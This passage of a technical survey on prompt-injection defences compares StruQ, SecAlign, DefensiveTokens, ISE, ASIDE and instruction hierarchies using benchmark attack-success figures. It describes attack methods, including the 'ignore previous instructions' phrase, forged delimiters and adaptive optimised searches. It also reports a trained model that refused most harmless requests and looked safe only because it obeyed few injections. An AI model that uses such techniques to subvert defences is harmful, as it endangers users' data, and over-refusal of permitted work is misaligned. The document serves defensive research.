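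DefensiveTokens stand at the front of the input, so they can't act as delimiters showing where the email begins. The model's ordinary chat format marks that boundary by putting the instruction in the system message and the outside text in the user message. Five vectors were enough to make the frozen layers treat those messages differently, which suggests that the layers could already distinguish them. A learnt rule about position may explain part of the effect, as it did with SecAlign, but probably not all of it. The TaskTracker benchmark specifies a position for each injection, in one example the middle of a word, and the average attack success rate there was 0.24%.

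*LTBD*, from October 2026, instead places its trained tokens at the boundaries. It adds four delimiters to mark the beginning and end of both the trusted instruction and the outside text, and training changes only their embeddings. The loss combines StruQ's objective with a weaker preference term that penalises the undefended model's response to the attack.

The table below averages the published results for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, in this case 0.34% as many as the model has.

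| Defence | What training changes | AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks | SEP, fixed attacks | GCG | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 79.6% | 95.2% | – |
| StruQ | All weights | 0% | 1.2% | 28.8% | −1.6 points |
| SecAlign | LoRA add-on | 0.6% | 14.0% | 37.4% | −1.1 points |
| DefensiveTokens | 5 embeddings | 1.7% | 4.3% | 48.8% | 0.0 points |
| LTBD | 4 embeddings | 0% | 1.9% | not reported | +1.5 points |

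Training a handful of embeddings, as DefensiveTokens does, works almost as well as full fine-tuning against fixed attacks, but not against GCG. On average, GCG succeeded 48.8% of the time against DefensiveTokens and 28.8% against fully fine-tuned StruQ. The rates varied widely by model, and for StruQ they were 2.9% on Llama 3-8B and 48.8% on Falcon3. SecAlign's advantage over StruQ also disappeared outside the Llama models. On Falcon3, GCG succeeded 81.7% of the time against SecAlign.

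LTBD's win rates are not directly comparable with those of StruQ and SecAlign. LTBD's published comparison takes the StruQ and SecAlign figures from the DefensiveTokens paper but scores the undefended models again, and the new scores are higher. Llama 3-8B with no defence, for example, gets 33.8% instead of 26.5%. Comparing LTBD's 35.7% with StruQ's 27.9% therefore exaggerates the difference, so the last column of the table gives each method's change from its own baseline.

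The experiment most relevant to boundary markers moved LTBD's four tokens from the boundaries to the front of the input. On Llama 3.1-8B, trained without the preference term, SEP attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with the tokens in front and 3.4% with them at the boundaries. This is direct evidence that marking the boundary helps, but DefensiveTokens, which also go in front, reached 2.8% on the same model and benchmark. Some other difference in training must have weakened LTBD's front-placed version, so placement probably helps less than the gap between 33.8% and 3.4% suggests.

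LTBD's claim to withstand adaptive attacks rests on a narrow test. The attacker surrounds the injection with forged delimiters in one of five patterns, and the highest success rate on any model was 0.48%. But the training examples included the same five patterns, and the paper reports no optimised attack such as GCG. The result confirms that typed imitations of a trained delimiter don't work, as StruQ had already shown, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about imperfect learning.

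### Chat formats in commercial models

OpenAI applied the same principle to a product in 2024, when Wallace and colleagues introduced its instruction hierarchy. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model learns to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, and to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. This expanded StruQ's two levels, prompt and data, to several. OpenAI reportedly deployed the scheme in GPT-4o mini, where attacks that began with "ignore previous instructions" succeeded 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues had no access to the model's weights and so could not run optimised attacks, which means this early result is weak evidence of how well the scheme resists determined attackers.

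Later commercial models resist injected instructions well on some tests and badly on others. The Meta-SecAlign experiments delivered the injections through the low-ranked tool role. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, where the planted instruction is a harmless question such as what a bed is for, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. This may be because developers train their models to resist dangerous tool calls in particular. A model that reliably followed instructions only from the right roles would have ignored the harmless questions too.

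The published formats behind this work mark only message boundaries. ChatML, an earlier OpenAI format, opens each message with a reserved token. OpenAI's 2025 harmony format, which has five ranked roles, and the Llama 3 format both add a header that names the role. Meta-SecAlign uses the same kind of header for its "input" role. In all of these formats, the tokens inside a message get the same embeddings whichever role the header names.

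Attack success rates for closed models can't be used to tell how their developers mark text internally. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures for the models of July 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. The gap between companies could come from better training on the same kind of delimiters, from a token mark, or from filters outside the model.

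## The case that no learned mark can be a security boundary

A sceptic about learned defences would care more about the 2% of cases in which 15 attempts got past Claude Opus 5 than about the gap between companies, because attackers decide how often to try. The same objection applies to token marks, since a model only tends to obey them because of its training, and nothing in the network enforces this.

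Let $x$ be the trusted text, $d$ the stranger's email and $a$ an action such as forwarding the user's mail. A real boundary would make the probability of the action the same whatever the stranger wrote:

$$P(a \mid x, d) = P(a \mid x, d') \quad \text{for all } d, d'$$

The summary, however, must depend on $d$ to be useful. In a language model, the same weights compute both the summary and the choice of action, so only training keeps the email's influence on the summary from spreading to the action.

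### Whistling into the telephone

Schneier compared the problem to one in the American telephone network. In the 1960s, AT&T's switches took commands over the same line that carried voices, and anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but each fix stopped only particular tricks. Signaling System 7 solved the problem in the 1980s by sending commands over a separate channel that callers could not reach. Schneier argued that nobody can repair a language model this way, because its usefulness comes from letting input change what it does. He expected piecemeal defences, though he also predicted that some researcher would eventually separate the paths for commands and data.

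Token marks don't separate a stranger's words from the operator's, because both still pass through the same layers of the model. After the redesign, the telephone switch ignored all sound on the voice line. A switch that worked like a marked model would still process every tone, with a label on those that came from callers, and would rely on training alone to ignore the labeled ones.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (Schneier on Security, 2025), goes further and suggests that prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's models, which process sequences of tokens although "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". The quoted claim is literally false, because *ASIDE* and segment embeddings are both such mechanisms, but it does fit the chat formats that commercial developers have published.

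The essay rejects delimiters because attackers can include them, and ranked roles because attackers can claim priority. The first objection doesn't apply to token marks, since nobody can type one. The second still applies, because an attacker can write text that claims the operator's authority, and the model's weights determine whether the claim or the mark has more effect. This supports a narrower version of the essay's statement, that a marked model has no mechanism that *enforces* token privileges.

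In July 2026, a short post on Schneier on Security said that attacks are impossible to prevent in the general case, though it granted that developers had become much better at blocking specific ones. It gives no argument for the impossibility. One reader objected that the paper the post was based on was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might not have the same weakness.

### One failure in 10,000

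Suppose a marked model wrongly obeys an untrusted instruction with probability $p$ on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k \approx 1 - e^{-pk}$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $k = 10{,}000$, this gives the 63% cited earlier for a classifier that is right 99.99% of the time. The attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 6,900 attempts and a 95% chance after about 30,000. Making the model ten times more reliable only multiplies the number of attempts needed by ten.

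These attempts can target different people. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) applies this formula to one attack text used on $k$ different inputs. For the email assistant, that could mean one planted line sent to 10,000 inboxes.

Real attempts are not independent, and some measured success rates are lower than the formula predicts. The security firm Gray Swan tested strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some tasks are probably easy to hijack and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts on the harder ones add little.

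An attacker who can learn from each response can need far fewer attempts than one who guesses at random. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets 20 yes-or-no choices about its wording right, which happens by chance about once in a million attempts. Random guessing would take about 727,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance of success. If each response shows whether the latest change helped, the attacker can settle one choice at a time and finish in about 20 attempts. Real feedback is much noisier, but the example shows why a low success rate for random attempts gives little protection against a search. Because a model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, a text that works once may keep working, including against other users.

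Nasr and colleagues saw this kind of improvement in an automated attack on a defence called Data Sentinel. Early attempts scored poorly, but the attacking model then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three relied on prompts, three on training, four on separate filter models and two on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

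The trained defences included StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. The adaptive attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, mostly with text disguised as a system-level message. The attacker could use the model's output probabilities and put text before the genuine data. The attacks used to train StruQ came after the data, so the change of position may have contributed to the failure.

The team tested Meta-SecAlign as a tool-using agent on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attacker could use up to 800 queries per scenario to search for a successful attack, and saw the system's responses but not the model's weights. When a filter was in use, the attacker also saw its verdict and confidence score. The table compares a fixed attack with this search.

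| System | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard filter | 0% | 64% | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. Meta-SecAlign's training made the attack harder, but needing 37 queries instead of 14 is a small obstacle for a program that can send hundreds. The PIGuard filter helped more, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Meta-SecAlign completed from 73% to 38%.

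Human attackers did even better. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. People even beat the challenge that paired GPT-5 Mini, on a low reasoning setting, with a prompt-based defence called Spotlighting, though only 0.4% of submissions worked.

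In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with more access, who knows the model's weights and the entire input, including the user's request. They compared GCG with a new attack, ASTRA, on 40 of the 208 test examples used in the StruQ and SecAlign papers, so each example counts for 2.5 percentage points. The rates below are for SecAlign.

| Tokens the attacker could optimise | Llama 3-8B, GCG | Llama 3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
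|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

SecAlign's developers had reported success rates of 8% on Llama and 1% on Mistral for the strongest of their three optimised attacks. The rise down each column is as worrying as the individual rates, because an attacker who can write a whole email is not limited to 35 tokens. StruQ did worse, with GCG and ASTRA together breaking 31 of the 40 examples on Llama and 38 on Mistral using 20 tokens. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found that adaptive GCG attacks weakened both defences further.

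Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often won't know the whole input, and their attack only had to make the model print one fixed word, so their results are best read as a worst case. The search against Meta-SecAlign is closer to a real attack because it needed no access to the weights and had to trigger actual tool calls.

None of these defences used a token mark. The experiments show that models can learn to resist the attacks they were trained on without learning a rule that holds against new ones. This is a reason to expect the same of marked models, but the experiments did not test them. Developers of marked models have run their own attack tests.

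Better training can also narrow the gap. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers optimised new attacks during training, and then only to the kinds of attack they had used. *SecPO* (2026) applies adversarial training to prompt injection. Against Llama 3.1-8B trained this way, GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time and another attack that needs access to the model's embedding weights succeeded 10.6%. These rates are low for attacks of this strength, but they come from the paper's own evaluation and are still far above one in 10,000.

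### Frontier models in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of agents on malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection, with the largest gains over Opus 4.8 in resistance to prompt injection. The table compares the 15-attempt rates with those for a single attempt, which Schneier on Security also reproduces. The last column shows what the 15-attempt rates would be if the attempts were independent, each at the single-attempt rate.

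| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% of the time against Luna, two less capable versions of GPT-5.6. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 widely applicable attacks, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored nearly perfectly. Repeated attempts with a collection of existing attacks are probably easier to resist than a long search for attacks that work against one particular model.

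Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against adaptive attackers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

A model that resists every attack in one setting may not do so in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

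Comparisons between companies depend heavily on Anthropic's publications. VentureBeat reviewed what each developer had released by about the end of May. It found that Anthropic gave results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

The developers don't claim a guarantee either. Anthropic called an adaptive attacker's earlier 1% success rate a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

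### What a fallible mark could still do

Supporters of token marks can accept this argument. The LessWrong post that proposed the single trust bit did not claim that models would always obey it. A mark could still lower the attacker's success rate, and how much that helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a mark cut the rate from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 2% chance of success instead of 18%. With 10,000 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed at either rate.

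An application can limit attempts by blocking a sender after repeated failures. This protects best when the attacker can't practise elsewhere. A determined attacker may test attacks on a private copy of the model, or on another account with the same product, and send the victim only the text that worked.

Ordinary software around the model can limit its actions whether or not the model follows its instructions. If the user asks only for a summary, that software can let the model read mail but refuse any call to forward or delete it. The planted line might still distort the summary, but it couldn't cause the model to forward or delete mail. Schneier recommended access controls of this kind in 2024. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS also describes, controls the flow of information through an agent to rule out indirect prompt injection deterministically.

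Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and related designs out of their tests because these systems plan their actions before reading any outside text, so most of the attacks were guaranteed to fail. They warn that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. If the user says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the right actions depend on the email and can't be fixed in advance. The software then has to allow more actions, and the model's own judgement matters again. A token mark would be most useful in cases like this, but a simple rule against obeying untrusted text would be wrong because the user wants the assistant to act on it.

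The two sides would judge a marked model by different tests. A strict sceptic wants a property that holds for every text an attacker could write. Nasr and colleagues make a comparison with cryptography, where a defence may rely on a computation being hard, but they would not accept a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day. They add that experiments can never prove a defence robust, only show that particular attacks failed. By this standard, a learned mark would not be a security boundary even if every attack tested against it failed.

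An advocate would compare a model trained with the mark to the same model trained on the same data with delimiters alone. The mark succeeds if adaptive attackers with equal access and an equal budget get through less often, and the model remains as useful. Pandya and colleagues suggest measuring success over a range of budgets, because a strong defence should weaken only slightly as the attacker's budget grows. If a mark raised the median number of queries an attack needs from 14 to 14,000, the advocate would have good reason to deploy it, but the sceptic would still want ordinary software to control deletions.

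## Results with marks added at the input

Researchers have tested two ways of marking tokens that change only the embeddings entering the first layer, and compared the resulting models with models trained on the same data using delimiters alone. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, and ASIDE rotates the embeddings of untrusted tokens.

### A vector for each privilege level

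ISE is a colour with one vector per privilege level. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, borrowed it from BERT, an early Google language model that used such vectors to tell two pieces of text apart. If the application assigns level $p_i$ to token $t_i$, the model starts from

$$h_i^{(0)} = E_{t_i} + S_{p_i}$$

where the matrix $S$ has one row for each of four levels: system, user, data and the model's own output. At a width of 4,096, that adds 16,384 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them together with all the model's other weights.

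The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama models with and without the vectors. They trained Llama-2-13B on the Alpaca dataset, either clean or with StruQ's planted instructions. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, after GPT-4o had split 10,000 of the prompts into system, user and data parts. A third version of the UltraChat data added examples with specific system prompts and several thousand attacks. The comparison models used reserved delimiters, either StruQ's or Llama 3's.

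The abstract reports gains in "robust accuracy" of up to 15.75 and 18.68 points. For injections, robust accuracy is the share of attempts in which the response does not contain the word "hacked", so a one-point gain is a one-point drop in attack success rate. The 15.75-point gain is for Llama-2-13B trained on clean Alpaca, whose average robust accuracy over four handwritten attacks rose from 50.60% to 66.35%. The attacks were StruQ's plain, "ignore" and fake-answer attacks, and one that puts an instruction after a run of escape characters. More than half of the gain came from the fake-answer attack, where robust accuracy rose from 7% to 40%.

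The 18.68 points are an average over a wider set of attacks on Llama-3-8B, including injections in the data or the user's message, attempts to extract the system prompt, and harmful requests. The gain was largest for the model trained without attack examples, but its results on prompt extraction probably overstate its robustness. Wu and colleagues found that this model followed instructions rather poorly and sometimes repeated only part of the system prompt, which they counted as a failed attack.

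The next table shows only attacks planted in the data, as success rates. In each row, both models had the same training data.

| Training data | Place of the injection | Delimiters alone | Delimiters and ISE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, clean | End | 49.4% | 33.7% | 15.8 points |
| Alpaca, clean | Both ends | 49.3% | 38.9% | 10.3 points |
| Alpaca with attacks | End | under 1% | under 1% | under 1 point |
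| Alpaca with attacks | Both ends | 17.1% | 9.7% | 7.3 points |
| UltraChat, no attacks | End | 49.8% | 25.4% | 24.4 points |
| UltraChat, no attacks | Both ends | 58.4% | 32.7% | 25.7 points |
| UltraChat with attacks | End | 22.5% | 17.4% | 5.1 points |
| UltraChat with attacks | Both ends | 40.7% | 32.8% | 7.9 points |

Much of the benefit disappears once the training data contains attacks, which a developer worried about injection would certainly include. A benefit of five to eight points remains, except where delimiters and training had already stopped nearly all attacks. In a test where GPT-4o kept revising the injection, ISE lowered the attack success rate from 60.1% to 42.8% without attack training, but only from 34.6% to 30.3% with it. Usefulness did not suffer, as AlpacaEval win rates stayed within about 1.5 points on Alpaca and rose by 4.1 points on UltraChat with attacks.

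ISE also needed reserved delimiters. Across 17 attacks on models trained on clean Alpaca, its vectors raised robust accuracy from 24.8% to 51.0% when the delimiters were reserved tokens, but accuracy stayed at about 25% with ordinary typed delimiters. This counts against the argument that a mark at every position makes boundaries unnecessary. One possible reason is that an imitation of a typed delimiter differs from the real one only in its mark, and clean training never required the model to distinguish them.

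Wu and colleagues also tested giving the data the user's vector instead of its own. With a plain injection, this cut the robust accuracy of the model trained on UltraChat without attacks from 82.2% to 76.4%. The delimiter model scored 64.4%, so about two thirds of the gain remained. Training with the vectors may have changed how the other weights respond to delimiters, or the user and data vectors may have ended up similar, since most UltraChat examples don't separate user text from data. The model trained on attacks depended more on the vector. The wrong mark cut its robust accuracy from 87.0% to 76.9%, below the delimiter model's 83.7%.

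### Turning an embedding through 90 degrees

ASIDE has two levels, instruction and data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For a data token, the model takes the numbers in its embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

The small embedding for "delete" used earlier, (0.4, −0.2, 0.7, 0.1), becomes (0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.7) in the stranger's email. The squares of the four numbers add up to 0.70 in both cases, so the length stays the same. Multiplying the two lists together position by position and adding the results gives

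$$0.08 - 0.08 - 0.07 + 0.07 = 0$$

which means that they are at right angles. The same holds for every word, because each pair contributes $-x_1x_2 + x_2x_1$ to the sum.

Unlike a colour, the rotation moves each word in its own direction, so weights that separate the two copies of "delete" might fail on another word. Zverev and colleagues rely on earlier findings that word embeddings occupy only a small part of the embedding space, which leaves room to place instructions and data in different parts. The rotation has no parameters to train, but the layers above must learn to process the rotated words during fine-tuning.

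To choose the angle, the researchers trained eight versions of Qwen3 8B, with angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees. The model separated instructions from data best at 90 degrees. The distance between the two copies of a word keeps growing up to 180 degrees, where every number changes sign, so distance alone can't explain the peak. At 90 degrees, neither copy has any component in the direction of the other. The researchers tested only one model, and another might have a different best angle.

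### The separation score

Zverev and colleagues measured separation on SEP, a dataset of 9,160 instructions with accompanying data. For each one, the researchers insert a probe, an unrelated request whose answer contains a known word. They put the probe in the instruction once and in the data once, and check for the word in each response. The score is

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{probes executed in the instruction but not in the data}}{\text{probes executed in the instruction}}$$

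A second figure, SEP utility, is the share of all probes that the model executes when they are in the instruction. If a model executes 600 of 1,000 probes when they are in the instruction, and 180 of those 600 when they are in the data, its separation score is 70% and its utility is 60%. The separation score leaves out probes that the model didn't execute in the instruction, so a model can't get a high score by being incapable.

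The team trained six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on 51,800 clean Alpaca examples. The comparison models had delimiters and a system prompt stating which part was the instruction. ASIDE raised every model's separation score. The gain was 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B (68.7% to 81.0%), 26.1 points for Qwen3 8B (45.3% to 71.4%) and 44.1 points for Mistral 7B.

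Mistral's gain came with a fall in SEP utility from 45.0% to 25.3%, so its final score is based on only a quarter of the probes. Zverev and colleagues attributed the fall to the measure being brittle, because the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B also lost 7.3 points of SEP utility and 2.7 points on AlpacaEval. The other four models kept or improved their SEP utility.

The separation score uses harmless probes, but the following table gives attack success rates, averaged over the six models, for injections meant to do something the user didn't want. BIPIA is a benchmark from the researchers who built the defence of the same name, and the StruQ attacks are Wu and colleagues' four handwritten attacks.

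| Attack | Delimiters alone | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, in ordinary text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, in code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, end of the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, both ends | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ASIDE achieved this without any attacks in its training data, which is good evidence that the rotation itself has an effect. But nearly all of the improvement in the last row came from Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. The average for the other four models fell only from 50.2% to 49.4%. For direct attacks, the researchers marked the user's message as data, and ASIDE lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, by less than three on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

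StruQ's training cut the success rate of similar attacks to near zero with delimiters alone, far below any of ASIDE's averages. Zverev and colleagues left attacks out of the training to isolate the effect of the architecture, so their experiments can't show whether the rotation helps a developer who already trains against injection. They also tested only fixed attacks.

### What happens to the rotation inside the model

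Zverev and colleagues looked for the mark in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B using a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a token's vector whether the token belongs to the instruction or the data. In half of the examples, they replaced the data with another instruction, so the wording did little to help the probe tell the two apart. With delimiters alone, the probe became reliable only after several layers. With ISE or ASIDE, it was right every time starting at the embedding, but in later layers its accuracy with ISE dropped to roughly that of the delimiter model, while its accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest. ISE's mark may fade, which would fit its weak results in these tests.

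A classifier can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the mark, the researchers took 1,000 SEP examples and switched the planted request to unrotated embeddings, leaving the words and delimiters unchanged. The ASIDE model then carried out the request almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence of use than the classifier's accuracy, because only the mark differed between the two runs.

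The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise instructions and applied it to the planted requests. It classified 39% of their tokens as instructions in the delimiter model and 15% in the ASIDE model. But the ASIDE classifier was trained on unrotated instructions and rotated data, so it may have partly detected the rotation rather than how the model interpreted the text.

Later layers could in principle rotate the data embeddings back and process them as if they were unmarked. Zverev and colleagues checked this by comparing the ASIDE model's vectors at the last input token with the delimiter model's. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, rose from near 0 to 0.8 by layer 8 and then declined to about 0.7. The corresponding figure for ISE exceeded 0.9, so ISE came closer to undoing its mark, though neither model did so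 fully.

### Both designs in other hands

The ISE column in the table above comes from a replication by Zverev and colleagues, who developed the rival design ASIDE, and ISE did poorly in it. On Llama 2 13B, Wu and colleagues had reported that ISE's vectors cut the success rate of the four attacks from 49.4% to 33.7%. Zverev and colleagues used the same 208 test examples and measured a fall from 45.3% to 44.2%, but they trained on another version of Alpaca and gave their delimiter model a fuller system prompt. They had a reason to favor ASIDE, but they chose training settings by validation loss from the same range for every design, and nothing in the set-up obviously put ISE at a disadvantage. The original gain may depend on details of training that neither team set out to study.

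ISE sometimes did better than ASIDE. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that it did so on direct injection for Qwen3. On the Purple benchmark, where attackers try to make the model output a forbidden word, they succeeded 58.2% of the time against ISE and 74.2% against ASIDE. The paper also recommends comparing each method's change from its own baseline, because ASIDE's absolute scores come from models that its developers trained themselves.

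A team that included three of ASIDE's developers retrained ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B for *Heads of Security*. This OpenAI model reasons at length and can call tools, so it is much closer to a real email assistant than the earlier models were. Two of the runs used the same clean Alpaca data and the same small set of added weights, and differed only in the rotation.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Rotation off | Rotation on |
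|---|---|---|
| SEP, planted requests carried out | 80.0% | 2.1% |
| SEP utility | 95.4% | 62.5% |
| SEP, empty or cut-off answers | 0.5% | 23.6% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without attacks | 64.2% | 8.4% |
| Purple, attacks successful | 8.8% | 51.2% |

On SEP, this is the largest like-for-like drop in successful attacks for any input mark discussed so far. But the marked model was close to useless as an agent and much easier to attack on Purple. Training all the weights gave a better balance of security and utility on SEP, where 8.7% of planted requests succeeded and utility was 89.6%. That model still completed only 9 of AgentDojo's 95 tasks, and the team didn't run the same full fine-tune without the rotation. They also trained versions on SecAlign's attack data without this control, so we don't know how much the rotation adds to attack training.

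In 79 of the 95 failed tasks, the model never received any output from a tool. For instance, it would say it was fetching a to-do list and then make no tool call. Only outside text was rotated, so those inputs contained no rotated tokens, and trouble reading rotated tokens can't have been the immediate cause. Learning to read rotated tokens probably disturbed weights that the model needed for ordinary text.

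The model had trouble with rotated text as well. When asked to summarise emails that included a property company's request for marketing videos, it described a request about tax credits that nobody had sent. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of security here, as it was with SecAlign at 70 billion parameters.

These failures don't contradict Zverev and colleagues' original results, which cover only single exchanges with models of up to 13 billion parameters. But they show that it can be hard to add a strong mark to a capable model using about 50,000 training examples. More varied training data might repair the damage.

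*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a "provenance-aware" version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct let through no attacks on three datasets unlike its training data. These datasets were fairly easy, since attacks succeeded only 17% to 24% of the time with no defence, and on each dataset at least one prompt-only defence cut the rate to between 2% and 4%.

### Five levels, with and without the vectors

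An email assistant that serves many customers has more than two sources of instructions. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rank five sources: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. These levels are numbered from 0 to 4, and any two can conflict, so there are ten possible pairings. The model used delimiters for every level as well as ISE vectors.

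The training objective is SecAlign's with one extra term:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,] - \delta\big)$$

The margin $\delta$ trains the model toward a wider gap between the right answer $y_w$ and the wrong one $y_l$, and it is larger for more serious violations. When an instruction at level $j$ conflicts with one at level $i$, which should take priority, the "linear" version sets $\delta = 0.3\,(j-i)$. The "bilateral" version sets $\delta = 0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$, which also gives more weight to protecting the highest levels. When an email contradicts the platform's rules, the linear margin is 1.2 and the bilateral one is 4.8. When it contradicts the user, both are 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bilateral version's target gap is at least 48 in the first case and at least 3 in the second.

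| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, delimiters added | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| No margin, with ISE | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Linear margin, with ISE | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Linear margin, without ISE | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Bilateral margin, with ISE | 83.8% | 5.7% |

Comparing the two linear rows isolates the effect of the vectors. Adding them improved conflict resolution by only 4.2 points, less than changing the margin did, but cut refusals of harmless requests from 57.6% to 2.4%. Bolliger and Jäger conclude that ISE mainly sets the threshold for refusing. Their explanation is that a model without the vectors can detect a block's delimiters but can't connect the block to a level, so it refuses structured prompts by default.

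The model without ISE obeyed the lower-ranked instruction less often than any other version, but it did so by refusing more than 60% of the prompts that contained a conflict. A test that counts only obeyed injections would make it look the safest. When a tool output conflicted with the user's message, as in ordinary prompt injection, it did the right thing less often than the model did before any training. The ISE vectors helped the model continue the user's task, which an email assistant must do as well as ignore injected instructions.

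The refusal result comes from one training run of each version on one model, and it's surprising enough to need replicating. StruQ and SecAlign trained models to separate two levels using delimiters alone, with little loss of usefulness, so delimiters don't always cause mass refusals. Using five levels instead of two may have caused them here, or the run without ISE may have gone wrong for some other reason. Bolliger and Jäger did not test optimised attacks.

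Their software works out each token's level by reading the delimiters, so the vectors contain no information that the delimiters lack. Any benefit must come from having that information at every position, which makes this a clean comparison between the two formats. The marks are also only as secure as the delimiters, because a forged delimiter that got past the application would change the vectors of all the text after it.

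## Results with marks added deeper in the network

A mark added at the input has to persist through every layer between the embedding and the output. Zverev and colleagues found signs that ISE's marks weaken as they pass through these layers.

Later layers can cancel a colour by adding its opposite to the residual stream, or add so much else that the colour becomes a small part of the total. Most models also rescale each running vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Suppose that a colour has length 0.5, and that the stream's length before rescaling grows from 1 at the first layer to 20 at the last. The colour is then half as long as the stream at the first layer, but only one fortieth as long at the last. A network can learn to copy and strengthen the colour along the way, but it has to learn this from examples. The obvious remedy is to add the mark again at later layers.

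### A table of vectors for each layer

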